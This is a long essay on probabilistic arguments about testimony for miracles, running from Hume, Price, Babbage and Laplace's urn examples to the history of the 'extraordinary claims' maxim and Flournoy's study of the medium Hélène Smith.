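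Suppose the odds of a resurrection are one to a trillion. Babbage got a figure of about this size by supposing that a trillion people had died and none had returned. If each witness is right 99 times in 100, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, so each report multiplies the odds by 99. After six witnesses the resurrection is still slightly less probable than not, because 99⁶ is about 941 billion. The seventh raises the odds to 93 to 1 in favour, a probability of almost 99 per cent. Richard Swinburne, in a review of Earman's book quoted by exapologist (2011), reports that Babbage needed eleven such witnesses. Eleven are enough, but seven will do if the miracle only has to be more probable than not. In an appendix on the Victorian Web, Babbage considers that test too and finds that some number of witnesses is always sufficient. Even witnesses who are right only 51 times in 100 would be enough if there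 were 691 of them.

If the witnesses are independent, this refutes the claim that testimony could never overcome the improbability of a miracle. Vanderburgh objects that Earman's proof assumes that all the witnesses are honest and saw the event correctly. But the version in Earman's 1993 article allows every witness to lie or make mistakes some of the time, as long as p is greater than q and their errors are independent, which is the difficult condition to meet.

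Millican complains that Earman hardly considers how anyone could know that witnesses are independent. *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018), a blog post, applies this worry to the New Testament. Paul writes that 500 people saw the risen Jesus, but that is one report, not 500. The later Gospel writers also knew earlier Gospels and drew on a shared oral tradition. Ordinary eyewitnesses influence each other too. Someone who only glimpsed a robber may "remember" a clown mask after hearing another witness mention one.

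In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that witnesses can fail to be independent even if they have never been in contact. His example, which the blog post quotes, is a prison turned inside out, with hundreds of sealed cells looking onto a central stage where a self-proclaimed prophet has promised a miracle. Each cell holds a sensible, sincere and sceptical witness who has never communicated with the others. Each witness writes down what happened and leaves, and the cell locks automatically. When investigators collect the reports, every one describes a man walking across the surface of a tank of water.

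Babbage's formula requires more than a lack of contact between witnesses. If the miracle did not happen, one false report must not make the next more likely, and if it did happen, one true report must not make the next more likely. Suppose the man on the water is a conjuror who reads the reports afterwards. The first shows him that the trick fooled somebody, so he becomes more confident that it fooled the person in the next cell, and more confident again after the second report. The reports are linked because the witnesses were all watching the same trick, even though they did not influence each other. True reports of a real miracle are also linked, since each shows that people could see clearly what was happening on the stage.

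A single shared error can undo the effect of any number of witnesses. Suppose that if no miracle occurred, there is a one-in-a-million chance of an illusion good enough to deceive everyone. Suppose also that without such an illusion, each witness independently errs one time in 100. The table starts from the same prior odds of one to a trillion.

| Witnesses who agree | Odds of a miracle if errors are independent | Odds with a one-in-a-million shared error |
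|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 billion | 1 to 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 to 102 million | 1 to 103 million |
| 3 | 1 to 1.03 million | 1 to 2.06 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10,400 | 1 to 1.05 million |
| 5 | 1 to 105 | 1 to 1.05 million |
| 6 | 1 to 1.06 | 1 to 1.06 million |
| 7 | 93 to 1 | 1 to 1.07 million |

With the shared error, the fifth witness adds nothing, and no number of witnesses can lift the odds above 1 to a million. The reports rule out the possibility that several people made the same mistake separately, but they cannot distinguish a miracle from a perfect illusion, because both would produce the same reports. The illusion started out a million times as probable as the miracle, and it still is. (The odds even fall slightly after the fourth witness. In this example a perfect illusion fools everyone, while one witness in 100 would fail to report a real miracle, so complete agreement begins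 to look a little suspicious.)

Ahmed's reply therefore depends on the starting odds. If the chance of an illusion that could fool everyone were one in 10¹⁵, a miracle would be the better explanation of seven matching reports. The hearer has to judge whether the event is more probable than all the witnesses being deceived together. This is Hume's own question, applied to the whole group rather than to one person.

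The reply also applies only to many reports of the same kind. The blog post suggests placing some witnesses under the tank and others among the people who built the stage. If they saw no glass platform or wires, their reports would make an illusion less likely, which reports from another hundred people in the cells could not do. An illusion might still deceive them, but it would have to be different and more elaborate.

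Ahmed admits that his arguments "do not after all realize" the "everlasting check" on superstition that Hume had promised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he accepts that something like Babbage's argument can still work without full independence, as long as the value of each additional witness does not shrink too fast. Suppose the first witness multiplies the odds by 2, the second by 1½, the third by 1⅓, and the nth by 1 + 1/n. After n witnesses the odds are n + 1 times what they were, so a trillion witnesses would bring a one-to-a-trillion event to about even odds. But if the nth witness multiplies the odds only by 1 + 1/n², the total multiplier never reaches 3.7, however many people testify. Whether agreement can establish a miracle therefore depends on how fast the value of each additional witness shrinks, and logic alone does not settle that.

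### Did Hume reason in numbers at all?

All these calculations give probabilities as numbers between 0 and 1. Vanderburgh argues that Hume did not think of evidence in this way, and that Earman has therefore attacked "a straw Hume". He follows Dorothy Coleman, who distinguishes this mathematical scale from one she calls Baconian, after Francis Bacon. The lowest degree of mathematical probability means that a claim is impossible, whereas the lowest degree of Baconian probability means only that nobody has offered any proof. The Baconian scale rises from there to full proof.

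Lawyers used the second kind of scale for centuries. Medieval commentators on Roman law normally required two witnesses for a conviction, and treated a single witness as "half proof". Modern criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt without saying what percentage that is. Vanderburgh notes that scientists do much the same. They consider the big bang theory far more probable than the steady-state theory (that the universe has always looked much as it does now), but few would say how many times more probable.

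Coleman's distinction helps most with the second half of the maxim, where Hume deducts the weaker evidence from the stronger. This is wrong as arithmetic. The chance of rolling a six is 1/6 and the chance of not rolling one is 5/6. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 4/6 against a six, and so apparently 2/6 in favour, which is double the right answer. The subtraction counts the unfavourable cases twice, since the 1/6 already takes them into account. Earman likewise thinks the probability of a miracle given the testimony already allows for lies and delusions, so there is nothing left to deduct. The deduction is more reasonable if Hume was weighing support rather than calculating chances. A jury that hears one very reliable witness on one side and three less reliable ones on the other may reach a verdict, but will not be very confident in it.

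Vanderburgh also thinks that Hume chose this approach knowingly. Hume discusses dice and chances elsewhere, so he knew the basic mathematics. He also read Price's reply, which used Bayes's ideas and objected that people rightly believe a newspaper about an improbable lottery result. Hume wrote back that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but he did not change his account of miracles in later editions. Earman takes the letter as a sign that Hume accepted numerical reasoning about miracles, while Vanderburgh thinks Hume was being polite, but the letter is weak evidence for either view.

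Defenders of the mathematical approach often say that people have no choice but to use it, because anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Suppose someone gives a six a probability of 2/6, as the faulty subtraction suggests, but correctly gives "not a six" 5/6. They should be willing to pay 2/6 of a pound for a ticket that pays a pound on a six, and 5/6 of a pound for one that pays a pound on anything else. Together the tickets cost 7/6 of a pound, but they always pay exactly one pound. Vanderburgh answers, correctly as a point of logic, that this proves only that degrees of belief must obey the rules if they are numbers, and not that they are numbers.

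However, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if Hume's argument is not mathematical, his defenders lose one of the obvious ways of showing that it is a good argument. They can still say that the evidence for a law of nature outweighs the testimony, but they cannot calculate by how much, or show that more testimony would not reverse the result. The legal tradition does not help them, because it also let testimony accumulate, with two half proofs making a full proof. One collection of real and forged documents from about the year 850 required 72 witnesses to convict a bishop, 44 to convict a priest and 7 to convict a doorkeeper. The number rose with rank, but it was always finite. Vanderburgh himself says that he has not settled which view of probability is correct, and claims only that Hume's is plausible.

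Vanderburgh also rejects Earman's assumption that it is reasonable to believe anything more probable than not. He thinks Hume's threshold for belief would have varied, and wrote in 2005 that "the more extraordinary the claim, the more extraordinary the evidence required". This standard is stricter than the maxim. He offers little to justify it beyond the remark that a good sceptic would not believe something with a 49 per cent chance of being false.

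### What remains of Hume's case

If Hume meant that no testimony could ever make a miracle credible, he was wrong. That claim needs either a prior probability of zero, which almost nobody now defends, or a guarantee that shared error always remains more likely than the miracle, which nobody has provided. Richard Whately satirised such strict scepticism in 1819, while Napoleon was still alive, by listing the improbabilities in Napoleon's career and concluding that the British government had invented him to promote national unity.

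Hume's rule of weighing the event against the falsehood of the report survives. It is correct, and even his critics accept it. His advice to be cautious about stories that people enjoy telling or have religious reasons to tell also survives, though Earman calls it a platitude. Campbell showed that religious feeling does not always favour belief. The zeal that leads Christians to accept a Christian miracle also leads them to resist a Muslim one, so a miracle that wins converts to a new religion has had to overcome its first hearers' prejudices. William Adams, another early critic, argued that the apostles would not have suffered for a story they knew to be false. That is a fair reply to the charge of fraud, but it does not rule out that they were sincerely mistaken.

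Hume's claim that no actual miracle has had good enough testimony is a judgement about history, so it depends on the records. Earman's own probabilities lead him to the same judgement, but he denies that Hume's general principles, or Bayes's theorem, could prove it to someone who assessed the records differently.

Hume's "general resolution" to ignore all testimony for religious miracles is harder to defend. Vanderburgh compares it to the way sensible people dismiss UFO stories without studying each one. That is a reasonable way to save time, but it is not evidence against any particular story, and someone who hasn't looked at a report can't know whether it is one of the better ones. Earman prefers to investigate case by case, though he admits this can be tedious. His example is Larry Kusche's book on the Bermuda Triangle. Kusche checked the supposed disappearances one by one and found, for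 instance, that the *Raifuku Maru* had sunk in a storm in full view of another ship.

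## What did Laplace's calculations add?

Richard Price thought Hume's argument rested on a plain mistake about improbability. Hume had told readers to weigh the improbability of an event against the improbability that its witnesses are wrong. Price replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that people routinely and rightly ignore this advice. Before a lottery, the odds against the tickets being drawn in any particular order are enormous. Afterwards, people believe an ordinary report of the result, although reporters make mistakes far more often than any given result comes up. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that Price was already trying to refute Hume in 1763, when he published Bayes's essay with an appendix of his own numerical examples.

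Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". People can see a rare thing as easily as a common one, and a man eight feet tall is as easy to see as a man of six feet. So Price thought that if a witness has no motive to lie and is wrong one time in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of anything the witness reports. He applied this to a ball drawn in the dark from a heap of 100. If the witness says the ball is black, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is, whether the heap held 33 black balls, ten, or only one.

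Earman, whose book reprints Price's essay, points out that Price was right about the lottery and wrong about the heap of balls. Laplace's chapter *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies* shows the difference between the two cases. It never mentions Price but rejects the same view in other authors.

### The numbered tickets and the white ball

Laplace imagines an urn containing the numbers 1 to 1,000. Someone draws one number, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. This announcement could come about in two ways.

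The witness may announce 79 because it was drawn (probability 1/1,000) and the witness is telling the truth (9/10), which has a combined probability of 9/10,000. Alternatively, another number was drawn (999/1,000) and the witness lied (1/10) by naming 79. A liar with no favourite number is equally likely to name any of the 999 numbers left in the urn, so the chance that the lie is "79" is 1/999, and the combined probability is 1/10,000. True announcements of 79 are therefore nine times as common as false ones, and the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10, the same as the witness's general rate of telling the truth.

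The second urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces that the ball drawn was white. The probability of a true announcement is again 9/10,000. A false one now requires only that a black ball came out (999/1,000) and that the witness lied (1/10), because anyone who wants to lie about a black ball has to say "white". That gives 999/10,000. The probability that the ball was white is

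9 / (9 + 999) = 9/1,008

or slightly less than 1 per cent. With 999,999 black balls and one white, it falls to 9/1,000,008, less than one in 100,000.

Before the announcement, the white ball and the number 79 were equally improbable, but a lying witness is much more likely to say "white" than "79". In 10,000 draws from either urn, the witness lies about 1,000 times. With the first urn, the lies are spread across all the numbers, so only about one of them is a false "79". With the second, 999 of them are a false "white".

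Both events start at odds of 1 to 999. In the odds formula, the witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the white ball and 8,991 for the number, because a false "79" is much rarer than a false "white". The testimony therefore raises the odds to 1 to 111 for the white ball and 9 to 1 in favour for the number.

Price's heaps work like the second urn. On his figures, a report of a black ball is about 82 per cent likely to be true when 33 of the 100 balls are black, 50 per cent when ten are black, and about 8 per cent when only one is. Price was right that the witness's eyes work equally well each time, but when 99 of the balls are white, there are 99 chances to mistake a white ball for a black one and only one chance to see a black ball correctly.

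Laplace's calculation does not refute another of Price's examples. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three and carries nine stories about uncommon events, such as a person living to 100, a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Price said that anyone who rejected all nine would be claiming that a paper which is right six times in nine is never right. That follows if two-thirds is the paper's record on uncommon stories, because such a record already reflects how rare the events are. Laplace's 9/10, by contrast, is the witness's record over all draws. At the second urn, the witness is right in 9,000 of 10,000 draws, but in only 9 of the 1,008 where the announcement is "white". Someone who had checked earlier announcements of "white" would know how rarely they were right without needing Laplace's calculation.

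The figure of 9/1,008 also assumes a witness who calls one black ball in ten white. Most people would do this much less often. If the witness called only one black ball in 100,000 white, and still reported a real white ball correctly nine times in ten, a report of "white" would make the odds about 90 to 1 that the ball was white.

### Witnesses with something to gain, and witnesses who make mistakes

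A witness's interests can make a report about the first urn improbable, much as it is with the second. Laplace supposes that the witness would gain credit if people believed that 79 had come out, and therefore names 79 in one lie out of every nine. The probability of a false "79" rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000, and the report is true with probability 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. Even if the same interest made the witness certain to tell the truth whenever 79 did come out, that probability would rise only to 10/121, or about 8.3 per cent.

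Price had noticed this effect. He said people would readily believe number 1500 was drawn first in a lottery, but would hesitate over number 1, although it is no less likely. They would also doubt a man who said he had walked through the Guildhall in London during a draw and heard his own age, the day of the month and the year come out together. If the man gave only the numbers, and his hearers spotted the coincidence themselves, they would have no more reason than usual to doubt him. Price explained that a surprising story gives people a reason to lie. He saw that a motive can lead many liars to give the same answer, but missed that this also happens without a motive when few answers are possible.

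Laplace then allows the witness to be mistaken as well as dishonest. There are now two ways to report the wrong colour: by lying about a ball seen correctly, or by being honest about a ball seen wrongly. There are also two ways to report the right colour, because a witness who mistakes a white ball for a black one and then lies about it will say "white". With n black balls and one white,

P(report of white is false) = n × P(wrong colour) / [n × P(wrong colour) + P(right colour)]

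Laplace gives no numbers here. If lies and mistakes are independent and each happen one time in ten, the witness reports the right colour 82 per cent of the time and the wrong one 18 per cent. With 999 black balls, a report of white is true about 0.45 per cent of the time, half the earlier figure.

The table gives the average number of true and false reports for each case.

| What the witness announces | Draws | True reports | False reports | Probability that the report is true |
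|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79 out of 1,000, with no interest in it | 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Number 79, which one lie in nine names | 10,000 | 9 | 111 | 7.5% |
| White, with 999 black balls | 10,000 | 9 | 999 | 0.89% |
| White, with 999 black balls, and mistakes as well as lies | 10,000 | 8.2 | 1,798.2 | 0.45% |
| White, with 999,999 black balls | 10 million | 9 | 999,999 | 0.0009% |

Earman argues that whether a religious miracle is more like the lottery numbers or the white ball depends on the case. If someone reports that a man walked across a lake, the witness may have been looking at an empty lake, or at a man hanging from wires too thin to see. If there are many things to see, and errors about them would produce many different stories, the case resembles the lottery. But if a crowd has come to the shore to see a holy man walk on water, most of its errors are likely to produce the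 same story, as with the white ball.

### The dead man seen alive

Laplace's opponents replied with an ingenious example of two trustworthy witnesses. One says that fifteen days ago he saw a man dead, and the other says that he saw the same man alive yesterday. The opponents argued that neither statement is strange by itself, so neither witness becomes less credible just because the two statements together imply a resurrection. In the French original of his *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités*, Laplace gives the source as the article "Certitude" in the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work. The English translation omits this reference and prints "reservation" instead of "resurrection".

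Laplace answered with two more urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. One witness reports that the first ball drawn was white, and another reports that the second was white. Each witness is right nine times in ten, and either report alone would have a probability of 9/10. But both can be true only if the first ball came from the white urn and the same ball was then drawn from among the million black ones.

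Laplace works out the probability of the two reports in four cases, depending on which witnesses are right. Over a common denominator of 200,000,200, they are:

- both right: 81
- only the first right: 9,000,000
- only the second right: 9,000,000
- both wrong: 1

The probability that both balls were white is therefore 81/18,000,082, or about one in 222,000. If the witnesses had been watching two separate pairs of urns, it would have been 81/100. One of the witnesses is almost certainly wrong, but nothing indicates which, so the probability that each is right falls from 90 per cent to about 50 per cent. Likewise, someone who hears that a man died and was later seen alive should suspect a mistake about either the death or the living man's identity, without having to decide which.

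When two witnesses report the same thing, its improbability can make their report more credible. Suppose that one witness is truthful nine times in ten and another seven times in ten, and both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held 100, the probability rises to 2,079/2,080, even though number 2 was much less likely to be drawn, because two liars who had not consulted each other would seldom choose the same number out of 99 wrong ones. The advantage disappears if they have consulted each other.

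### What Laplace meant by "extraordinary"

If improbability alone made an event extraordinary, every lottery result would be extraordinary. Laplace avoids this in his sixth principle, where he says that people sort possible events into classes and regard as extraordinary those in classes with very few members. (The English translation calls the classes extraordinary, but in the French it is the events.)

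A hundred heads in a row has the same probability as any other particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses, about one in 10³⁰. It seems extraordinary because people separate the sequences with an easily grasped pattern from the far more numerous irregular ones. Drawing the only white ball from an urn with 999,999 black ones is extraordinary because people sort the balls by colour. Drawing the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers is just as unlikely, but it is ordinary because nobody has put that number in a separate class.

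Laplace's sentence about strong proofs comes immediately afterwards. He reasons that the less probable an event is, the more probable lies and mistakes become in comparison. (People often credit Laplace with the sentence about the strangeness of the facts, but Flournoy wrote it later.) Under this definition, the rule covers the white ball and the hundred heads but not the lottery number. A reader who takes "extraordinary" to mean simply "improbable" will make the mistake Price accused Hume of.

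The classes depend partly on who does the sorting. Laplace imagines finding printers' letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". Chance could produce that arrangement as easily as any other, but the word is in use, so it is far more probable that somebody arranged the letters. If no language contained the word, nobody would suspect that someone had arranged them. Laplace gives no rule for choosing classes, and almost any result looks special to somebody. For example, Price's man at the Guildhall heard three numbers that meant nothing to anyone else in the room.

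Even when the classes are fixed, how far to trust a report depends on where false reports tend to fall. Suppose the million balls are numbered and the only white one is number 475,813. A witness who reports number 475,813 without regard to colour is 90 per cent likely to be right, if any lies scatter over the other numbers, but a witness who looks only at the colour and announces "white" is almost certainly wrong, even though both report the same event. The small size of the event's class matters when false reports tend to fall into that class, as they do when the witness has only two colours to choose from.

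### Could any evidence be strong enough?

Laplace says that nobody would believe a man who claimed to have thrown a hundred dice and seen them all land on the same face, which has a probability of about one in 10⁷⁷. People who saw it happen would believe their eyes only after examining all the circumstances and calling in other witnesses, to rule out a hallucination or a trick. After that, Laplace writes, they "should not hesitate to admit it", and nobody would try to explain it away by supposing that the laws of vision had failed. He infers that people are more confident that the laws of nature are constant than that a one-in-10⁷⁷ event did not happen. Testimony that a law had been suspended would therefore need "immense weight".

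In the next paragraph Laplace goes further, saying that some things are so extraordinary that "nothing can balance their improbability". His calculations do not support this if the improbability is finite. For example, the urn might hold a million balls, only one of them white, and a witness might always recognise the white ball and falsely announce it only once in every 100 million draws of a black one. If this witness reported a white ball, white would be about 100 times as likely as black. Earman points out that for any fallible witness, there is some story too improbable to believe on that witness's word, but it does not follow that there is a story too improbable to believe on any possible witness's word.

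Laplace may have meant only that people are never likely to get enough evidence for a miracle. He immediately complains that Racine and Pascal accepted the cure of Pascal's niece as a miracle, the case Hume had added to his essay, because miracles did not seem improbable in their century. He also believed that every event follows necessarily from earlier ones, which leaves little room for a law of nature to be suspended. But "immense weight" implies that some amount of testimony would be enough, and Laplace never reconciles the two statements.

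Elsewhere in the essay, Laplace warns against dismissing unexplained phenomena too quickly. His examples are animal magnetism, a supposed new natural force, and the claims that people with sensitive nerves are affected by the sun and moon or by nearby metals and running water. He says people know so few of nature's forces that it would be "unphilosophical to deny the phenomena" only because nobody can yet explain them. He adds that a real effect may not appear in every trial, since a weak effect is easily disturbed. He thinks people should examine a phenomenon more carefully the harder it is to accept, and that the theory of probability can help them decide how many observations they need.

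This advice is compatible with the remark about improbability if the remark concerns only events that contradict well-established laws. An unexplained effect might have an unknown cause, and investigators can repeat the experiment until the evidence is strong enough, but nobody can repeat a miracle known only from old testimony. Testimony may also get weaker as people pass it on. If a story passes through twenty people, each reliable nine times in ten, Laplace puts its probability at less than one in eight. However, an effect that seems to break a law may turn out to have an unknown cause, and Laplace gives no test for telling the two kinds of event apart in advance.

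### The promise of infinite happiness

Laplace also considered an argument that a very large promised reward can make up for weak evidence. He attributed it to Pascal and said that the mathematician John Craig had put it in geometrical form. In the argument, witnesses say that God has promised an infinite number of happy lives to those who obey a certain instruction. However improbable their claim is, an infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so on this argument everyone should obey.

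Laplace answers that the size of the promise makes the witnesses less credible, because people who invent a reward have every reason to invent the largest one. He compares them to a witness who wants people to believe that the highest number in an urn has come out, and who names it in half of all lies. If there are N numbers, and the witness lies with probability d, the probability that the report is true is less than

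1 / (1 + Nd/2)

With one lie in ten, the probability is 1/51 for 1,000 numbers and 1/50,001 for a million. If each number stands for that many happy lives, multiplying the promised lives by these probabilities gives about 19.6 lives in the first case and just under 20 in the second. The result never reaches 20, however large the promise becomes.

This works because Laplace treats every possible number of lives as equally probable at the start, so the larger the maximum, the less probable it is. Pascal could reject that assumption. If the infinite reward had a fixed prior probability of one in a million, and the chance of a false promise also stayed fixed, the product would again be infinite. Laplace shows that a promise can become less credible as it grows, but he does not show that its credibility must always fall fast enough to cancel the growth.

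### Laplace's answers to the five questions

1. Is it about testimony, or about all evidence? The urn calculations concern testimony, but the sixth principle applies to any observed event and its possible causes. Laplace also discusses what people should make of their own eyes, in the case of the dice, and of experiments, in the case of animal magnetism.

2. What makes a claim extraordinary? It reports an event from a class with very few members. The event need not break a law of nature, and a white ball from an urn breaks none. Laplace treats the suspension of a natural law as a more extreme case.

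3. What does it demand? "Strong proofs", which in the calculations means evidence that would seldom arise through lies or mistakes if the event had not happened. They do not have to be of an unusual kind. A witness who is wrong one time in ten is enough for the number 79, and nowhere near enough for the white ball.

4. Can anyone meet the demand? By the arithmetic, yes, for any event with a probability above zero. Laplace's remark that nothing can balance some improbabilities says otherwise, but he gives no calculation to support it.

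5. Does it govern belief, or action? The rule about strong proofs governs belief. For action Laplace has a separate rule, that the possible benefit multiplied by its probability should at least equal the possible loss multiplied by its own. An improbable event can therefore still be worth acting on if enough is at stake.

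## Who used the saying before the modern skeptics?

English writers had been asking for extraordinary proof for a century when Laplace asked for "strong proofs" of extraordinary facts. The earliest example on O'Toole's list comes from Benjamin Bayly, the rector of a church in Bristol, who wrote in 1708: "These matters being very extraordinary, will require a very extraordinary proof." Three more examples on the list date from 1738, 1740 and 1741. All four predate Hume's essay, which never uses the phrase.

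Bayly's *An essay on inspiration* asks first what proofs a prophet needs to convince himself, and then what proofs he must produce to convince the world. Hume's essay deals only with people in the world's position, who have to judge someone else's word. Prophets were in the news when Bayly wrote. *The French Prophets* (Laborie, 2010) describes how inspired Camisards, Protestants from southern France, arrived in London in 1706. Bayly's first edition came out the following year, though the timing alone does not show that he had them in mind.

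### A test for prophets

The American clergyman William Craig Brownlee used a version of the saying against the Quakers in 1824, in a passage that Loxton quotes. Some Quaker women claimed to prophesy, and Brownlee replied that anyone who wants to be believed and obeyed as a prophet must show miraculous or prophetic powers. The church had always demanded this, he wrote, and every true prophet had complied. He argued that nobody owed Quaker women obedience, because they could neither work miracles nor predict the future. He wrote that "extraordinary claims can rest only on extraordinary proofs", whereas "common proofs" are enough for ordinary claims.

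Other Christians used the same test to defend their own faith. In 1895 Ely Vaughn Zollars argued that Christ had passed it by supporting his claim to be divine with miracles, teaching and fulfilled prophecies. The clergyman William Gordon used it in 1856 against the Spiritualists, who believed that the dead send messages through people called mediums. In 1878 he used it to defend the miracles of the Bible. He argued that if God might reveal truths to people, we should expect miracles, because nothing else would win human confidence so well. In terms of the odds formula, he was arguing that miracles have a higher prior probability than Hume allowed.

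### Miracles as proof and miracles as claims

Brownlee treats a miracle as proof that somebody speaks for God, while Hume treats the miracle itself as a claim to be proved by testimony. Both can be right, since a miracle can be evidence for one thing and still need evidence itself. But the need for testimony can take away most of the miracle's force as evidence.

Suppose a true prophet would certainly restore a blind man's sight, and only one false prophet in a million could. For someone who knows the cure is real, the likelihood ratio is a million in the prophet's favour. Later readers have only a report of the cure. If one false prophet in a hundred attracts a false report of this kind, the report's likelihood ratio is just under 100. The rarity of real cures among false prophets then hardly matters, because false reports are so much more common.

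Brownlee could ask the Quakers of his own day for a miracle and see whether they performed one. But his only evidence for the apostles' miracles was old reports, the kind of evidence Hume was questioning.

The idea that strange events in particular need proof predates Hume. Arthur Ashley Sykes, an English clergyman, wrote in 1740 that "Every man has a right to demand extraordinary evidence for any extraordinary fact". In 1800 Beilby Porteus, the bishop of London, wrote that miracles "require very strong evidence", which he presumably thought Christianity had.

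Four years later the American deist Elihu Palmer wrote, "I ought to have extraordinary evidence, to induce me to believe extraordinary things." Deists believed in a creator but rejected revelation, so Palmer was on the other side of the argument from Sykes and Porteus. His sentence differs from Sykes's mainly in emphasizing how much evidence it would take to convince him rather than who has to supply it.

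### Jefferson and the stones from the sky

Thomas Jefferson applied the idea to a nonreligious question. Silliman and Kingsley's *An Account of the Meteor, Which burst over Weston in Connecticut* describes a meteor that exploded over the town early on 14 December 1807 and dropped stones. According to *More on Jefferson and Weston from Burke*, a citizen offered to send one piece for Congress to examine, and Jefferson, then president, replied that a scientific society would be better qualified.

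The same source repeats a story that Jefferson had already dismissed the evidence with the words "it is all a lie". His reply to Daniel Salmon, sent on 15 February 1808, is more careful. In *who is the liar now*, the museum at Monticello, Jefferson's house, calls his reaction cautious but "nowhere near as benighted" as the legend suggests.

Jefferson wrote, "We certainly are not to deny whatever we cannot account for." But he added that when people report facts that bear no analogy to the known laws of nature, "their verity needs proofs proportioned to their difficulty". He would weigh how far the phenomenon conflicts with everything observed before, how strong the testimony is, and how prone the senses are to error. He admitted that it might be hard to explain how the stone came to be where Salmon had found it, but asked whether it was any easier to explain how it had got into the clouds.

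This made the fall look stranger than it was. Scientists came to accept that these stones arrived from space, so they never had to get up into the clouds. Jefferson had compared the explanations he could think of, which did not include the right one. But he left the question open and hoped that qualified people on the spot would establish "the actual fact".

### Flournoy and the medium Hélène Smith

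Théodore Flournoy, a professor of experimental psychology at Geneva, turned the two halves of Jefferson's advice into rules for research. There is no sign that he knew the letter. He had some experience with tricks. Psi Encyclopedia's *Théodore Flournoy* describes an 1893 visit to his laboratory by a father and daughter who performed telepathy on stage. The daughter failed whenever her father could not make any sound.

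At the end of 1894, Flournoy began attending the séances of a woman he called Hélène Smith. Alvarado explains that her real name was Catherine Élise Müller. She worked for a commercial firm in Geneva and claimed to have been a fifteenth-century Indian princess and Marie Antoinette in earlier lives. She also claimed to visit Mars in spirit, and wrote in what she said was the Martian language. A spirit named Leopold, supposedly the eighteenth-century adventurer Cagliostro, watched over her and sent messages by rapping on a table.

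Flournoy (1900), in *From India to the Planet Mars*, describes dinners at which Smith, in a trance, ate and talked as Marie Antoinette. Her companions tried to catch her out by mentioning telephones and bicycles, and she was often quick enough to look puzzled. But she let the word "tramway" pass before remembering that she ought not to understand it. She also smoked a cigarette at first, but after the other guests remarked that the queen would not have done so, she took imaginary snuff and sneezed instead.

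Flournoy thought Smith's subconscious, influenced by the people around her, made up these characters from things she had read or heard and forgotten. He used the term cryptomnesia for the return of such memories when the person does not recognise them as memories. He did not think Smith was cheating.

### The principles of Hamlet and Laplace

Much of what Smith did seemed to go beyond what science could explain. Flournoy called such phenomena "supernormal" and set out two principles before judging them.

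- **The principle of Hamlet:** "All is possible."
- **The principle of Laplace:** "The weight of the evidence should be proportioned to the strangeness of the facts."

Flournoy took both ideas from Laplace's advice about animal magnetism, which was to examine unexplained phenomena with extra care and not to deny them. He called the two halves of this advice "inseparable", like the two faces of a medal, and stated them separately only to make them clearer.

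Flournoy wrote that people who forget the first principle become like the opponents of Galileo who refused to look through his telescope, or the learned societies that denied that stones fall from the sky. Those who forget the second become credulous. If a stone drops onto the floor at a séance, it may have passed through the wall, or it may have come in somebody's pocket. Flournoy's point is that these explanations are not equally possible.

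In the odds formula, the principle of Hamlet rules out a starting probability of zero, and the principle of Laplace requires more evidence the lower the starting probability is. The second principle is useless without the first, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Flournoy wished he could put numbers on the strangeness of a fact, the weight of the evidence and the proportion between them, but saw no way to do it. If strangeness is the odds against a claim and weight is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, a fixed proportion between them requires the same final odds for every claim, rather than higher odds for stranger ones.

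Flournoy thought that the strangeness of a fact depends heavily on the temperament, religion and philosophy of the person judging it. He therefore recommended that anyone writing about strange facts begin by confessing their own leanings. He did so himself before discussing spirits, telling his readers that he was a Christian, that séances tended to make him laugh, and that he would prefer the spiritualists to be wrong.

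### How Flournoy applied the two principles

| Phenomenon | How strange Flournoy found it | Did he accept that it happens? | Did he accept it in Smith's case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects arriving in a closed room | Very, since solid matter would have to pass through walls | Not on the existing proof | No |
| Objects moving without contact | Less so, since it upsets only physiology | Yes, as practically certain | Probably not |
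| Telepathy | Hardly at all | Yes, provisionally | He found no striking proof |
| Messages from the dead | Not absurd in itself | Not yet | He found no trace of them |

The objects had arrived at sittings held in the dark in 1892 and 1893, before Flournoy knew Smith. They included violets, Chinese coins and seashells with the sand still on them. He later saw some of them on display and agreed that they were real. This didn't show how they had arrived, since a coin from a sitter's pocket would look the same. He wrote that he was "tempted" to apply Laplace's remark that nothing can balance the improbability of some things. He added at once that this did not mean declaring all such stories false in advance.

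Flournoy believed that some people could move objects without touching them, mainly because he had attended séances with the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino at the home of the physiologist Charles Richet. He thought that doubting what happened there would mean distrusting his own senses or supposing that Richet and his colleagues were impostors. He passed over a more likely explanation, that a skilled performer had deceived honest men. But he admitted soon afterwards that someone might one day expose the trick, and said he would be the first to laugh.

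Flournoy was stricter about Smith. One evening, during a visit from a man whose company upset her, an orange rolled off the piano to her feet. After the man left, two oranges disappeared from the piano and turned up by the front door, about ten yards away, as if thrown after him. Flournoy considered whether her anger had moved them, but thought it more natural to suppose that she had unknowingly thrown them herself while nobody was paying attention. The translator's preface nevertheless reports that he credited her with the power to move objects, and the Psi Encyclopedia repeats this.

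Flournoy thought telepathy needed much less proof. He believed that active brains must give off waves of some kind, and that these must affect other brains, however slightly. Few readers today would agree, and anyone who finds telepathy as strange as flying coins will want far more evidence than he did.

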